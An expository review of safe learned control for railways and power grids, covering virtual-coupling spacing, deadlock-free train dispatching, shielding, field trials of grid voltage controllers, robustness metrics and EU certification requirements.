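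### Keeping a safe distance from the train ahead

The train ahead can also limit a train's speed. On traditional lines, a train may not enter a block of track until the previous train has completely left it. *Comparing Lazy Constraint Selection Strategies in Train Routing with Moving Block Control* (2024) explains the more efficient moving block system, in which a train must stay behind the actual rear of the train ahead by its full braking distance plus a small margin, as if the train ahead could stop instantly.

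Virtual coupling goes further. Trains exchange their positions and speeds by radio and run closer together, on the assumption that the train ahead also needs some distance to stop. Li and colleagues use the minimum gap

$$d^* = d_0 + \max\Big(0,\; \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}\Big),$$

where $b$ is the follower's ordinary braking rate, $b_{\text{lead}}$ is the leader's emergency rate, and $d_0$ is a margin of 10 metres. With rates of 1.5 and 1.8 m/s² and both trains at the same speed, the gaps before adding the margin are as follows.

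| Speed | Moving block | Virtual coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 133 m | 22 m |
| 50 m/s | 833 m | 139 m |

The controller's guarantee matters more in virtual coupling, because the spacing controller can't rely on existing train protection as a backstop. That protection is based on the full braking distance, so it would immediately brake a follower running 32 metres behind another train at 20 m/s. Virtual coupling therefore needs a new form of protection.

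#### A barrier for the gap

Li and colleagues use control barrier functions, which restrict the force at each moment so that the gap between trains can't shrink below its minimum. Their controller isn't learned, but the same restriction could be applied to a learned policy's output. In a simulation of three trains, the gaps stayed above the minimum and within 15 metres of it. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

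They also delayed the leader's messages by 400 milliseconds for part of the run. Late messages are less dangerous than they seem, because the follower uses them to predict where the leader would stop in an emergency. If the leader has braked less hard than in an emergency stop since sending the message, it will stop further along the track than predicted. In the test, the follower responded to the delay by holding its speed or braking, and the gap grew to almost 300 metres. The delay reduced the line's capacity but did not cause a collision.

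Wrong braking rates are more dangerous. Suppose both trains run at 20 m/s with the minimum gap of 32 metres, and the leader makes an emergency stop. If the follower can brake at only 1.2 m/s² instead of 1.5, it hits the leader after about ten seconds, moving 6 m/s faster. *An artificial potential field approach for virtual coupling train control* addresses this risk by supervising complete braking curves for trains with different brakes and changing track conditions.

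Li and colleagues don't guarantee that a suitable force always exists. When none does, they suggest allowing small violations, as many projection filters do. *A learning model predictive control for virtual coupling in railroads* (2025) makes a similar allowance for speed. Its controller follows a precomputed speed profile based on the train's braking ability, but includes a term that lets the train exceed it.

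Terlizzi, Glielmo and Liuzza (2026), in *A Safe and Robust Control System Architecture for Trains Virtual Coupling*, put a barrier-function layer around interchangeable controllers. Their architecture allows for delays, lost messages and uncertain train parameters. They tested it on a simulator developed with the Italian railway company.

#### Learned spacing

*Tracking interval control for urban rail trains based on safe reinforcement learning* (2024) formulates control of the gap between metro trains as a CMDP and solves it with an augmented Lagrangian. In simulation, the controller's safety score was 30% better than that of DDPG with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier and 60% better than with a fixed one. Its efficiency score was also better, by 40% and 30% respectively, so the safety gain didn't come simply from leaving larger gaps.

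Still, the constraint applies only on average, so a better safety score helps compare learning methods but doesn't guarantee a safe gap on any one run.

In *Synthesis of dynamic modelling framework and optimal control strategy*, Wanli, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first solve a game against the uncertain movements of the train ahead to find all the safe strategies, much as a shield does. They then use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, to select the safe strategy that keeps the speeds and gaps steady. The usual relative-braking rule assumes that the follower accelerates as hard as possible until a delay ends. Solving the game, which accounts for what can really happen, gave a set of safe states 17.95% larger than the rule's.

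With four simulated trains, the safe version kept the gaps about as steady as Q-learning without a safety constraint. It also did better than Q-learning restricted by the usual rule, so here using the more exact model improved performance and kept the guarantee.

Trains on the same line also share a power supply, which adds limits on voltage and current. *Algorithmic Energy Management in Constrained Railway Traction Networks* (2026), a systematic review, found no eligible study of learned control for several trains on a constrained supply, and no settled method for verifying that such control is safe.

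## Dispatching many trains without deadlock

Two trains can obey every speed limit and still end up facing each other on one track, with neither able to go forward. Dispatchers prevent this by deciding which train goes first and by which route. When a breakdown or delay upsets the timetable, they have to reschedule. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) defines rescheduling as choosing routes and schedules so that delays spread as little as possible. This is hard because of the scale of rail networks. Switzerland's main railway runs more than 10,000 trains a day over 13,000 switches, according to Flatland Association's *Welcome to Flatland*.

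### Safe from collision but stuck

Interlocking is the control system that reserves a stretch of track for one train before letting it move. It allows only movements that are safe from collision and derailment, but dispatchers can still cause a deadlock, in which trains block each other permanently (Luteberget, 2021, *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction*).

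Suppose train 1 has to go from station A to station B, and train 2 from B to A. A single track joins the stations, with a signal halfway that divides it into two sections. Each station has a spare track for an arriving train.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | no progress, but both can still finish |
| goes | waits | both can finish |
| waits | goes | both can finish |
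| goes | goes | deadlock at the signal |

In the last row, each train enters an empty section that interlocking has reserved for it, so there is no risk of a collision. But each train then needs the section that the other occupies. Railways can prevent this case by locking the direction of the whole line, but larger deadlocks are harder to rule out. In one of Luteberget's examples, two long trains approach each other on a line with four passing places, all too short for the trains to pass each other. Both trains can still move, but they are bound for deadlock.

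That state obeys the rules now but is not persistently feasible. Resolving the deadlock usually requires pushing or pulling trains backwards. Luteberget notes that deadlocks rarely happen in Europe, where most trains are short passenger trains, and are a more pressing problem in North America because of its long freight trains.

Dispatching decisions are discrete, so results for continuous control don't carry over directly. As with switching power lines, a filter has to approve or block each move, because there is no action halfway between waiting and going. Here it also has to consider the trains together, because whether one can safely go depends on what the others do.

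### Checking a move for deadlock

*Linear-Time Optimal Deadlock Detection for Efficient Scheduling in Multi-Track Railway Networks* (Doshi, Tripathi and colleagues, 2024) defines a safe state as one from which some sequence of moves brings every train to its destination. Checking whether a state is safe by trying every sequence takes far too long on a large network. *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets* (Oriolo and Russo Russo, 2024) reviews proofs that this check is NP-hard even on simple grids where each location holds one train, so no known method is fast in every case.

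The problem becomes easy if every station and every connecting section has at least two tracks. Each train defines an arrow from its location to the next location on its route. Doshi and colleagues prove that the state is safe exactly when every full location has a path of arrows to a location with a free track, which a computer can check in time proportional to the number of trains.

Suppose a line has three stations in a row, each with two tracks. The western and middle stations each hold one eastbound train, and the eastern station holds two westbound trains. If the train in the western station moves to the middle, the middle and eastern stations are both full, and no train in either can leave because each needs a track in the other. If a westbound train moves to the middle instead, it frees a track in the eastern station, and every train can finish its trip.

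Many railways have single-track sections. Oriolo and Russo Russo cite a figure of only about 11% double track in the United States in 2015. Doshi and colleagues handle such sections by moving a train all the way to the next place with several tracks before moving any other train.

They compared their exact rule with a cautious one, which lets a train stop only where another track remains free, and a greedy one, which requires only that the train has two possible moves ahead. The table gives the average departure delay in minutes on three parts of the Indian network and two invented ones.

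| Network | Cautious rule | Greedy rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajmer | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Kanpur | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Konkan, mostly single track between stations | 60.3 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Invented, 100 trains | 777 | 216 | 169 |
| Invented, 500 trains | 1,488 | deadlock | 1,228 |

The cautious and exact rules never caused a deadlock, while the greedy rule caused deadlocks on three of the eight invented networks. On the Konkan line, the average delay was about 18 minutes longer under the cautious rule than under the exact one, because the cautious rule held trains that could have moved safely. Doshi and colleagues used a hand-written scheduling policy and leave open how much the exact rule would help a learned policy.

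### Flatland and what it leaves out

Researchers often test learned dispatchers in Flatland, an open-source simulator whose partners include the Swiss, German and French railways. The network is a grid in which each cell contains a piece of track and can normally hold only one train. At each time step, a train can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop, or carry on as before. It can't reverse, and it disappears when it reaches its destination.

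Trains also break down in the Flatland simulator. According to AIcrowd, which ran the Flatland competitions, they stop at random times for a random number of steps, blocking the trains behind them. The length of each stoppage is known once it starts.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) criticises several of Flatland's simplifications, including that trains either stop or cruise, with no gradual acceleration. Each Flatland train also fits in one cell, so it can't be too long for a passing place, and Luteberget's freight-train deadlock can't occur. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* uses a much more detailed model, including interlocking and the actual track sections that detect trains, so that railways can use its plans directly. Flatland versions 4.0.5 and 4.0.6 added intermediate stops, bridges and gradual speed changes,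 according to the Flatland Association's *Environment* page.

Learned dispatchers did badly in the 2020 competition. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the winning program in *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning*. It searched for routes without learning, and in 15 minutes it reached the score that the best reinforcement learning entry reached in eight hours. They suggest that the learned dispatchers did badly because of deadlocks, since whether a train should take the left or right track can depend on the full routes of many other trains.

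### Separating departures from routing

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to departures. Flatland uses the forward action both to put a train on the network and to keep it moving, and fewer than 15% of a trained policy's forward actions were departures. A single policy for both therefore gets little practice at departures, which determine how crowded the network becomes.

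Their semi-hierarchical method trains two policies. The departure policy decides whether to send a train out or wait one step, based on how full the network is, how much time remains, and where the train's two shortest routes conflict with those of trains already running. Once the train has left, the routing policy decides at each switch whether to keep it on its planned route, move it to another, or stop it.

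Castagna and colleagues trained both policies to imitate a tree search, which simulates sequences of actions, so this is not a policy-gradient method. They discarded examples from trains that failed to arrive. They trained the routing policy first, until more than half of 15 trains reached their destinations, and then trained the departure policy with 10 to 50 trains.

Castagna and colleagues tested the method on 50 random episodes at each of five traffic levels, from 7 to 80 trains. The baselines were a greedy controller that takes the shortest route, a planner based on the 2020 winner, a deadlock-avoidance heuristic with fixed routes, and TreeLSTM, which uses a single learned policy. With 7 or 10 trains, the planner delivered the most, though all the methods except the greedy controller did about equally well. In heavier traffic the new method delivered the most, and they report nearly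 twice as many arrivals as the baselines.

In the 80-train test, about half the trains arrived, and on average at most four (5%) ended in deadlock. The other 36 or so either never departed, which Castagna and colleagues count as cancelled, or were still on their way when the episode ended. The method cancelled many trains in heavy traffic, and the trains that arrived had longer delays, which grew with traffic.

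#### A doubtful baseline

The comparison with the planner is hard to trust. Li and colleagues' program delivered every train in all 400 tests of the competition's first round, including tests with 80 trains on maps of similar size. It also had a rule that makes deadlock impossible, yet Castagna and colleagues report deadlocks for their version. They attribute the weaker results to the constant train speed in their tests, saying the original planner ran with mixed speeds. But Li and colleagues write that all trains in the 2020 competition ran at the same speed.

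A shorter time limit could explain why fewer trains arrived, but it would not cause deadlocks. Most likely, the reproduced planner left out the rule, or the deadlock count included trains that were only waiting. Until someone settles this, the test is stronger evidence that using two policies works better than using one than it is that learning works better than planning.

### Safety by holding trains back

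A deadlock rate means little without the number of cancellations, because a dispatcher that never lets a train depart has no deadlocks. The rate also depends on whether trains that never departed are counted. If 4 of 80 trains deadlock and 36 never depart, the rate is 5% of all trains but 9% of those that departed.

In Castagna and colleagues' tests, much of the safety came from holding trains back. The learned routing policy with greedy departures matched the full method with up to 10 trains, but in heavier traffic it deadlocked about as often as the greedy controller. The learned departure policy with greedy routing reduced deadlocks by cancelling trains. These results contradict the paper's claim that the routing policy ensures deadlock-free planning.

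Holding trains back can still be the right decision, because a deadlock on the main line can block everyone, while a train waiting at a station delays its own passengers. In heavy traffic, this caution helped the full method deliver more trains than the greedy controller. But the departure policy was too conservative when there were few trains. A real railway would also have to decide which trains to cancel, whereas here trains were cancelled when they had waited too long to arrive in time, regardless of their importance.

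The 5% is also an average, so it could mean four stuck trains in every episode or forty in one episode out of ten. Dispatchers would find the second much harder to deal with.

### Promises between trains

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) aim to prove that no train ever ends in deadlock, even though each train chooses its own actions. In the two-train example, a shield for train 1 that has no information about train 2 must allow for train 2 entering the line at any moment, so it has to hold train 1. Train 2's shield has to hold train 2 for the same reason, and neither train ever leaves.

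Guaranteeing that train 2 always gives way to train 1 solves this problem. Train 1 can then go, and train 2 can follow once the line is clear. Adalat and colleagues call a set of such guarantees, one for each train, a contract. Each train may assume that all the others' guarantees hold. This could easily become circular, with every guarantee depending on another that hasn't been established, so their program checks the whole contract at once before training starts.

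The program first checks that the promises together imply the global rule that no train is ever in deadlock. It then turns each promise into a small automaton that records whether the train has kept it, much as a shield for one train does with a speed rule, and combines these automata with a model of the railway. Let $W$ be the set of combined states in which every promise still holds. The program keeps a state $x$ in $W$ only if it can give each train $i$ a non-empty list of actions $R^i$ such that

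$$\text{Post}(x, a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } a \in R^1 \times \dots \times R^n,$$

where $\text{Post}(x,a)$ contains every state that could follow when the trains take the joint action $a$. Removing one state can make others fail the test, so the program repeats it until $W$ stops shrinking. If the starting state is still in $W$, the contract is certified.

At the start of the example, train 1's list contains "wait" and "go", and train 2's list contains only "wait". Both combinations are safe, so the trains don't have to communicate before each move.

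#### What the theorem guarantees

If a contract is certified and every train always picks from its own list, the system never leaves $W$, every train's promise holds, and no deadlock occurs in any run. This hard constraint holds both during and after training. A second theorem lets the program switch between certified contracts while it learns which one earns the most reward, as long as it does so only between episodes.

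The proof assumes that the model is finite, includes everything the real system can do, and identifies deadlocks correctly. Each episode must begin in a state that the certificate covers. Each train must be able to work out its list from the contract and its own observations, and the shield must be active at every step.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any train arrives, because two trains that wait forever at their stations are not in deadlock. Adalat and colleagues also prove that the best safe policy is available if some certified contract permits it, but they don't prove that the learning program will find that contract or policy.

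#### Two trains for twelve steps

The Flatland test ran two trains on a single-track grid of 7 by 3 cells, with no breakdowns and at most 12 steps per episode. The program considered 4,097 contracts, about as many as its preset limit allowed, and certified 337 of them.

Adalat and colleagues trained the trains with independent PPO, which gives each train its own policy, and with a version of Q-learning. In the benchmarks where ordinary separate shields were possible, including Flatland, contracts led to higher rewards than those shields did, and closer to those of a shielded controller that chooses every train's actions centrally. The results come from three training runs per method.

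Training with contracts and PPO took 1.04 hours on average, the same as PPO with no shield and slightly less than the 1.06 hours with ordinary shields. These times exclude the search for certified contracts, and the paper doesn't report how long that took. The search is likely to be the main obstacle on a larger network. If each train can be in 20 positions, two trains have 400 combinations of positions and ten trains have about 10 trillion, not counting the states of the promises. The 80-train test is far too large for this method unless someone finds a way to divide the network into small parts.

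### When a train breaks down

Li and colleagues give an example of how a breakdown causes a deadlock. Train 1 should pass a junction before train 2 comes the other way, but it breaks down before getting there. If train 2 keeps to its planned times, it passes the junction first and meets train 1 head-on.

Relying on timing to prevent deadlock is a mistake. Luteberget points out that whether trains can still reach their destinations depends on where they are, not on how long each move takes. A temporary breakdown therefore can't make a safe state unsafe unless other trains make the wrong moves during it.

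Li and colleagues' program prevents this by fixing the order in which trains pass each point. Train 2 has to wait for train 1, however long the repair takes, but every train is guaranteed to arrive eventually. The rule can hold trains unnecessarily, so the program also replans some routes after a breakdown. In tests that Li and colleagues generated, replanning reduced total travel time in 261 of 400 cases, by an average of 20%. Another deadlock-free method reserves the direction of travel along a train's whole route. With 1,006 trains, it delivered 66% of them within the time limit, compared with 96% for the winning program.

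A finite delay can still be very long. Li and colleagues consider 50 trains in a closed loop that can move only if all of them move at once. If each train breaks down about once every 250 steps, for 35 steps on average, the chance that all 50 are working at a given moment is 0.14%, so the trains hardly move even though they are not permanently deadlocked.

Doshi and colleagues' exact rule also doesn't depend on timing, but it is vulnerable to breakdowns on single track. Their method moves a train all the way through a single-track section before moving any other. If that train breaks down partway, the scheduler must either hold all the others or let some move and risk filling the station that the broken-down train needs to enter.

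The contract theorem can cover breakdowns if the model includes them, because the certificate has to account for every state that could come next. The Flatland model didn't include them, so a breakdown could put the trains in a combination of positions, at a given time step, for which the program never computed any lists of actions. The theorem would then no longer apply, even if the trains were still in a safe state. Adding breakdowns would increase the number of states, since the model would have to record which trains are out of service and perhaps for how long.

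Castagna and colleagues included breakdowns of 20 to 50 steps, which makes their 5% more realistic than a proof about trains that never fail. But they made each train more reliable as they added trains. With 80 trains, each one broke down about once every 7,200 steps, so the network as a whole had a breakdown about every 90 steps, the same as with 10 trains. The 2020 competition allowed breakdowns nine times as often with 80 trains. Castagna and colleagues also don't separate deadlocks that followed a breakdown from those caused by crowding, so their results don't show how the deadlock rate would change on a day with more breakdowns.

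A track failure is harder to deal with than a delayed train because it can make a safe state unsafe before any train moves. In the three-station example, closing the one free track in the middle station leaves the middle and eastern stations full, and the trains in each wait for a track in the other.

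## From simulator to control room

Learned controllers already run some real equipment. The public cases that Su and colleagues list are mostly small or low-risk, such as gas turbines, building cooling and coal-fired boilers. The documented trials for transmission grids fed a controller live or recorded data and simulated the effects of its actions.

### Controllers that ran real equipment

In Google's data centres, a learning program adjusts the cooling. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the one that should use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checks this choice before carrying it out. In later live tests at two commercial sites, a similar program saved about 9% of the energy at one and 13% at the other.

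DeepThermal, which four coal-fired power plants in China have used, treats combustion as a CMDP and solves it with Lagrange multipliers. It learned from one to two years of plant records, so it didn't have to experiment on a boiler. In tests of 60 to 90 minutes, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%. The tests were long enough to measure efficiency but provide little evidence about rare violations.

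Su and colleagues consider safe reinforcement learning unsuitable for core grid dispatch because it may occasionally break a limit. They also rule it out for protection relays, which must respond to every kind of fault within milliseconds.

### The Jiangsu voltage trial

Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, describe a controller that they installed in the control centre of China's Jiangsu Electric Power Company in November 2019. It used soft actor-critic to choose voltage settings for five power plants near Zhangjiagang, on a network of 45 substations and about 100 lines. Every five minutes, it received a snapshot of the grid from the company's energy management system and proposed new settings within 20 milliseconds. A power-flow calculation then predicted the resulting voltages, line flows and losses.

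Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The controller produced valid settings for all but about 43 of them, a success rate of 99.41%. At least one voltage was out of range in 1,019 snapshots. The proposed settings fixed the problem in 1,014 of these and reduced it in the other five. Losses fell by 3.6% on average.

These improvements appear to be calculated rather than measured on the grid, since Diao and colleagues describe the results as numerical simulations on real snapshots. They add that a pilot to apply the program's commands directly, by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone, was still under way. In such a pilot, each action changes the grid that the controller sees next. A test on separate snapshots can't show whether repeated corrections would build up into an oscillation.

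The data raise two further doubts. The team duplicated and shuffled the snapshots before splitting them into training and test sets, so most test snapshots probably had a copy in the training set. The 7,249 snapshots also cover only about 60% of the five-minute intervals in those six weeks. The team trained only on snapshots for which the power-flow calculation found a solution, and the calculation is more likely to fail when a grid is under stress.

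### Later tests with grid operators

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar prototype in a provincial control centre in East China. The design checks each action with a power-flow calculation before anyone implements it. Existing automatic systems already corrected voltages and generation, so the program had to deal with the problems that remained.

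The voltage controller fixed every violation in at most two attempts on about 3,000 recorded test snapshots. A separate controller adjusted 150 generators and kept five important transmission corridors below 90% of their limits. The paper doesn't report how many test snapshots started with a violation, so it is hard to tell how demanding the tests were.

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested voltage controllers offline on the grid model of ISO New England, a regional grid operator in the United States. They trained one controller on 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it on ten new ones under different loads, for a total of 5,000 scenarios. It fixed the voltages in one step in every scenario, but ten outages are a small sample.

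On two smaller grids, Shi and colleagues also trained controllers on models with errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of every line, then ran them on the correct model. The controllers still corrected the voltages, though losses sometimes rose. This is encouraging, but the test left out other differences between a model and a real grid, such as late or missing measurements.

Fixing every violation isn't enough for an operator, because changing equipment settings causes wear. In another of the researchers' experiments, on a 200-bus grid, one controller changed the settings of about 16 transformers per case. After they added a reward for leaving equipment alone, the average fell to about 11.

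### Operator tools in Europe

Some European operators already let software take control actions. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has a tool called Optimizer that selects and activates control energy, the reserve power that balances supply and demand. Swissgrid's operators regularly check the results. Swissgrid calls Optimizer an AI tool, but it may not use reinforcement learning, since a demand forecast and an ordinary optimiser could do the same job.

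Switching is less advanced. NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, compared tools that recommend changes to a grid's layout. It found that a handful of transmission operators were in the early stages of using machine learning, and that no tool yet handled thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room. Results from a switching project described by FFG, Austria's research funding agency, appeared in a joint paper with staff of the Dutch operator TenneT. The project's software is a research prototype that leaves decisions to people, and FFG says it is not ready for a control room.

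The rail evidence is further from real-world use. Zhao's train controller used data from a metro line in Chengdu but drove a simulated train, and Castagna and colleagues tested their dispatcher in Flatland, a rail simulator.

### AI4REALNET and its levels of control

AI4REALNET is a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Staff from the grid operators RTE and TenneT and from the Swiss and German railways contributed to its *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024). The project simulates power grids with Grid2Op, railways with Flatland and air traffic with BlueSky.

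CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report on the EU's research portal, distinguishes three levels of control:

- **Full human control.** The program recommends, and a person decides. Tjhay and colleagues give an example from the project. A dispatcher watching for overloads receives a suggested action with its predicted effect and the program's confidence. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for something else.
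- **Co-learning.** People and the program learn from each other. The program might infer an operator's priorities from past choices, for example.
- **Full AI-based control.** The program acts by itself. Mussi and colleagues still expect people to supervise it.

The level of automation changes what a safety guarantee has to cover. A person who makes the decisions acts as a safety filter, but only if they have the time and information to spot a bad recommendation. A program that acts by itself needs an automatic filter or a fallback that works without human help.

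#### The evaluation scheme

The project's evaluation scheme has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Besides reliability and efficiency, it covers how well a system adapts, how much work it creates for operators, and whether they trust it. Separate programs simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks so researchers can measure how far performance falls and how quickly it recovers.

CORDIS covers the work up to September 2025 but gives no violation rates for the project's safe reinforcement learning agents. It reports that an agent trained by imitation outperformed the deep reinforcement learning baselines, which is evidence for imitation rather than safe policy gradients.

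The project is releasing its power-grid software as an open-source platform called AINETUS. Bessa's *AINETUS* lists safe reinforcement learning among the platform's components but gives no results for it. Bessa, who coordinates the project, planned to have the components running together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. That would test whether the software works in an operator's computing environment, not whether it can safely control a grid. According to LF Energy, an open-source foundation, the platform's main use is helping operators relieve congestion, with voltage control planned for later. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* explains that one of the platform's two original use cases concerns moving the assistant from simulation to real operation.

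### Robustness and resilience

Tjhay and colleagues define robustness as the ability to keep performing well when something disturbs the system, and resilience as the ability to adapt and recover after performance has dropped. They apply both to congestion management, where a controller has to relieve overloaded lines.

An average return can hide the difference. Suppose a controller runs a grid for 28 days while some of its measurements are wrong. Each of these three outcomes earns 95% of the normal reward:

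| What happens | Lowest reward, as a share of normal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is 5% lower at every step | 95% | not needed |
| Reward is zero for 34 hours, then normal | 0% | complete |
| Grid runs normally, then blacks out 34 hours before the end | 0% | none |

The first controller is robust, the second is resilient, and the third is neither.

To measure robustness, Tjhay and colleagues run the same controller with correct and with corrupted measurements. They compare the total reward, count how often the chosen action changes, and record how long the grid survives. They also divide the reward by the number of actions, because a controller might keep its reward up only by switching far more often.

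For resilience, they record how long performance takes to reach its lowest point and how long it then takes to reach its best level again. If $R^u_k$ and $R^p_k$ are the rewards at step $k$ with correct and corrupted measurements, the area between the two curves measures the total effect:

$$\text{area} \approx \sum_k \big(R^u_k - R^p_k\big).$$

A short, deep drop and a long, shallow one can have the same area, so the area can't replace the other measures.

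#### Results on the 14-bus grid

Researchers tested an existing switching controller over 35 episodes of up to 28 days, using random sensor errors and two deliberate attacks. One, a gradient attack, shifted readings to make the controller's preferred action look worse. The other, a learned attacker, used reinforcement learning to decide when and how to interfere.

| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Steps to lowest reward | Steps to recover | Area per 1,000 steps |
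|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random error at 20% of steps | 6.1 | 479 | 527 | 47 |
| New random error at every step | 33.7 | 431 | 405 | 78 |
| Gradient attack | 1.7 | 476 | 467 | 10 |
| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 424 | 518 | 109 |

Total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal under random errors and the gradient attack, but both fell below 30% under the learned attacker. Testing with random sensor faults alone would therefore have missed the controller's worst weakness.

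The attacks weren't equally strong, though, because the learned attacker could also set readings to zero or to a very large number. A control room's error checks might catch such changes, so the result may overstate what a hidden attack could do.

Recovery times can also be misleading on their own. The figures for the learned attacker look much like the others, although the grid survived less than a third as long as normal, because a collapsed grid produces no more slow recoveries to count. The area also rises and falls irregularly as random errors become more frequent. It is 146 when errors occur in 40% of steps but 55 when they occur in 60%, which suggests that 35 episodes are too few to estimate it well.

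### Human guidance during training

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) proposes bringing an operator's judgement into training. The only "human" in its experiment is a program that imitates how an operator might correct a voltage problem.

At each step, the policy proposes settings for capacitors and batteries, and a simulation predicts the voltages. If any would leave the 5% band, the program tries switching a capacitor. If that isn't enough, it adjusts a battery's reactive power $Q$ by

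$$\Delta Q = \frac{\Delta V}{S},$$

where $\Delta V$ is the voltage change needed and $S$ is the change that one extra unit of reactive power produces. Suppose the predicted voltage is 1.06 and each extra 10 kVAr raises it by 0.002. Lowering it to 1.05 takes a reduction of 50 kVAr. If a violation remains, the program adjusts the battery's active power too.

Training aims to produce a policy that doesn't depend on its shield. The simulated grid runs the shield's corrected action, but the policy learns from both the rejected action and the correction. The rejected action always gets a lower score, and an extra training term pulls the policy towards the corrected one. Training also penalizes voltage violations through a Lagrange multiplier.

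Akter and Nazaripouya then switched the corrections off and tested each policy on a 13-node network for 50 episodes of 24 steps.

| Method | Voltages outside the band | Largest deviation from nominal | Power loss (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 7.5% | 11.0 |
| SAC | 0.49% | 5.8% | 5.0 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.41% | 6.1% | 5.4 |
| Rule-based corrections in training | 0.36% | 5.7% | 5.6 |
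| Guided corrections and a multiplier | 0% | 4.9% | 4.4 |

The guided policy had no violations and the lowest losses, so it seems to have learned from the corrections. But 50 clean episodes are limited evidence, and the largest deviation was only 0.1 percentage points inside the limit. A small error in the network model could use up that margin.

The method also needs a simulator that can preview every action during training. If an operator has one that is fast and accurate enough, they could leave the checks on after training. Real operators would tire of reviewing thousands of proposals, and they might disagree with each other.

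### Legal and certification requirements

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The duties for such systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

A program that can trip a line to protect it is clearly a safety component under the EU AI Act. One that only suggests cheaper switching plans is less clearly so, although Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to measure robustness. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, defines relevant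 properties for neural networks, but mainly for tasks such as classification.

The Act applies to railways mostly through separate EU rail law. European rail standards assign each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 4, dangerous failures must occur less than once in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million hours (34,000 years) without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore also rely on design analysis, strict development processes and independent review.

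#### Evidence that could meet them

A learned train controller doesn't have to meet level 4 if separately certified automatic train protection can stop the train whatever the controller does. Engineers then have to show that the controller can't interfere with the protection. The same approach could work on a grid if a separate filter checks every action. A proof about a short filter is much easier to review than one about a neural network with thousands of weights, but reviewers still have to examine the filter's model and its fallback.

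Formal verification can provide evidence about the neural network itself. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and an action that would be unsafe for them, and a program either proves that the network never chooses that action in that range or finds an input for which it does. A proof covers every input in the range, which testing cannot do. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini note in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* that engineers have to write such properties by hand and that checking them is too slow to do during training. The proof also covers only which action the network chooses, so it relies on the engineer having correctly specified which actions are unsafe on the grid.

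Their own method sends the policy back during training to states where it previously acted unsafely. On a grid with six substations, this gave Lagrangian methods a better balance between reward and violations. This improves training but doesn't prove that the final policy is safe.

The measures from Tjhay and colleagues fit Article 15 more directly, because they show how a controller responds to faulty and manipulated inputs. But they don't yet have passing thresholds, and Tjhay and colleagues leave it to future work with decision-makers to decide how much performance a certified system may lose.

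Field trials can provide evidence that simulations can't, especially if engineers record every action that an operator or filter rejects. But even a six-week trial without a violation, the same length as the period in the Jiangsu data, would be compatible with violations on up to 6.9% of days.
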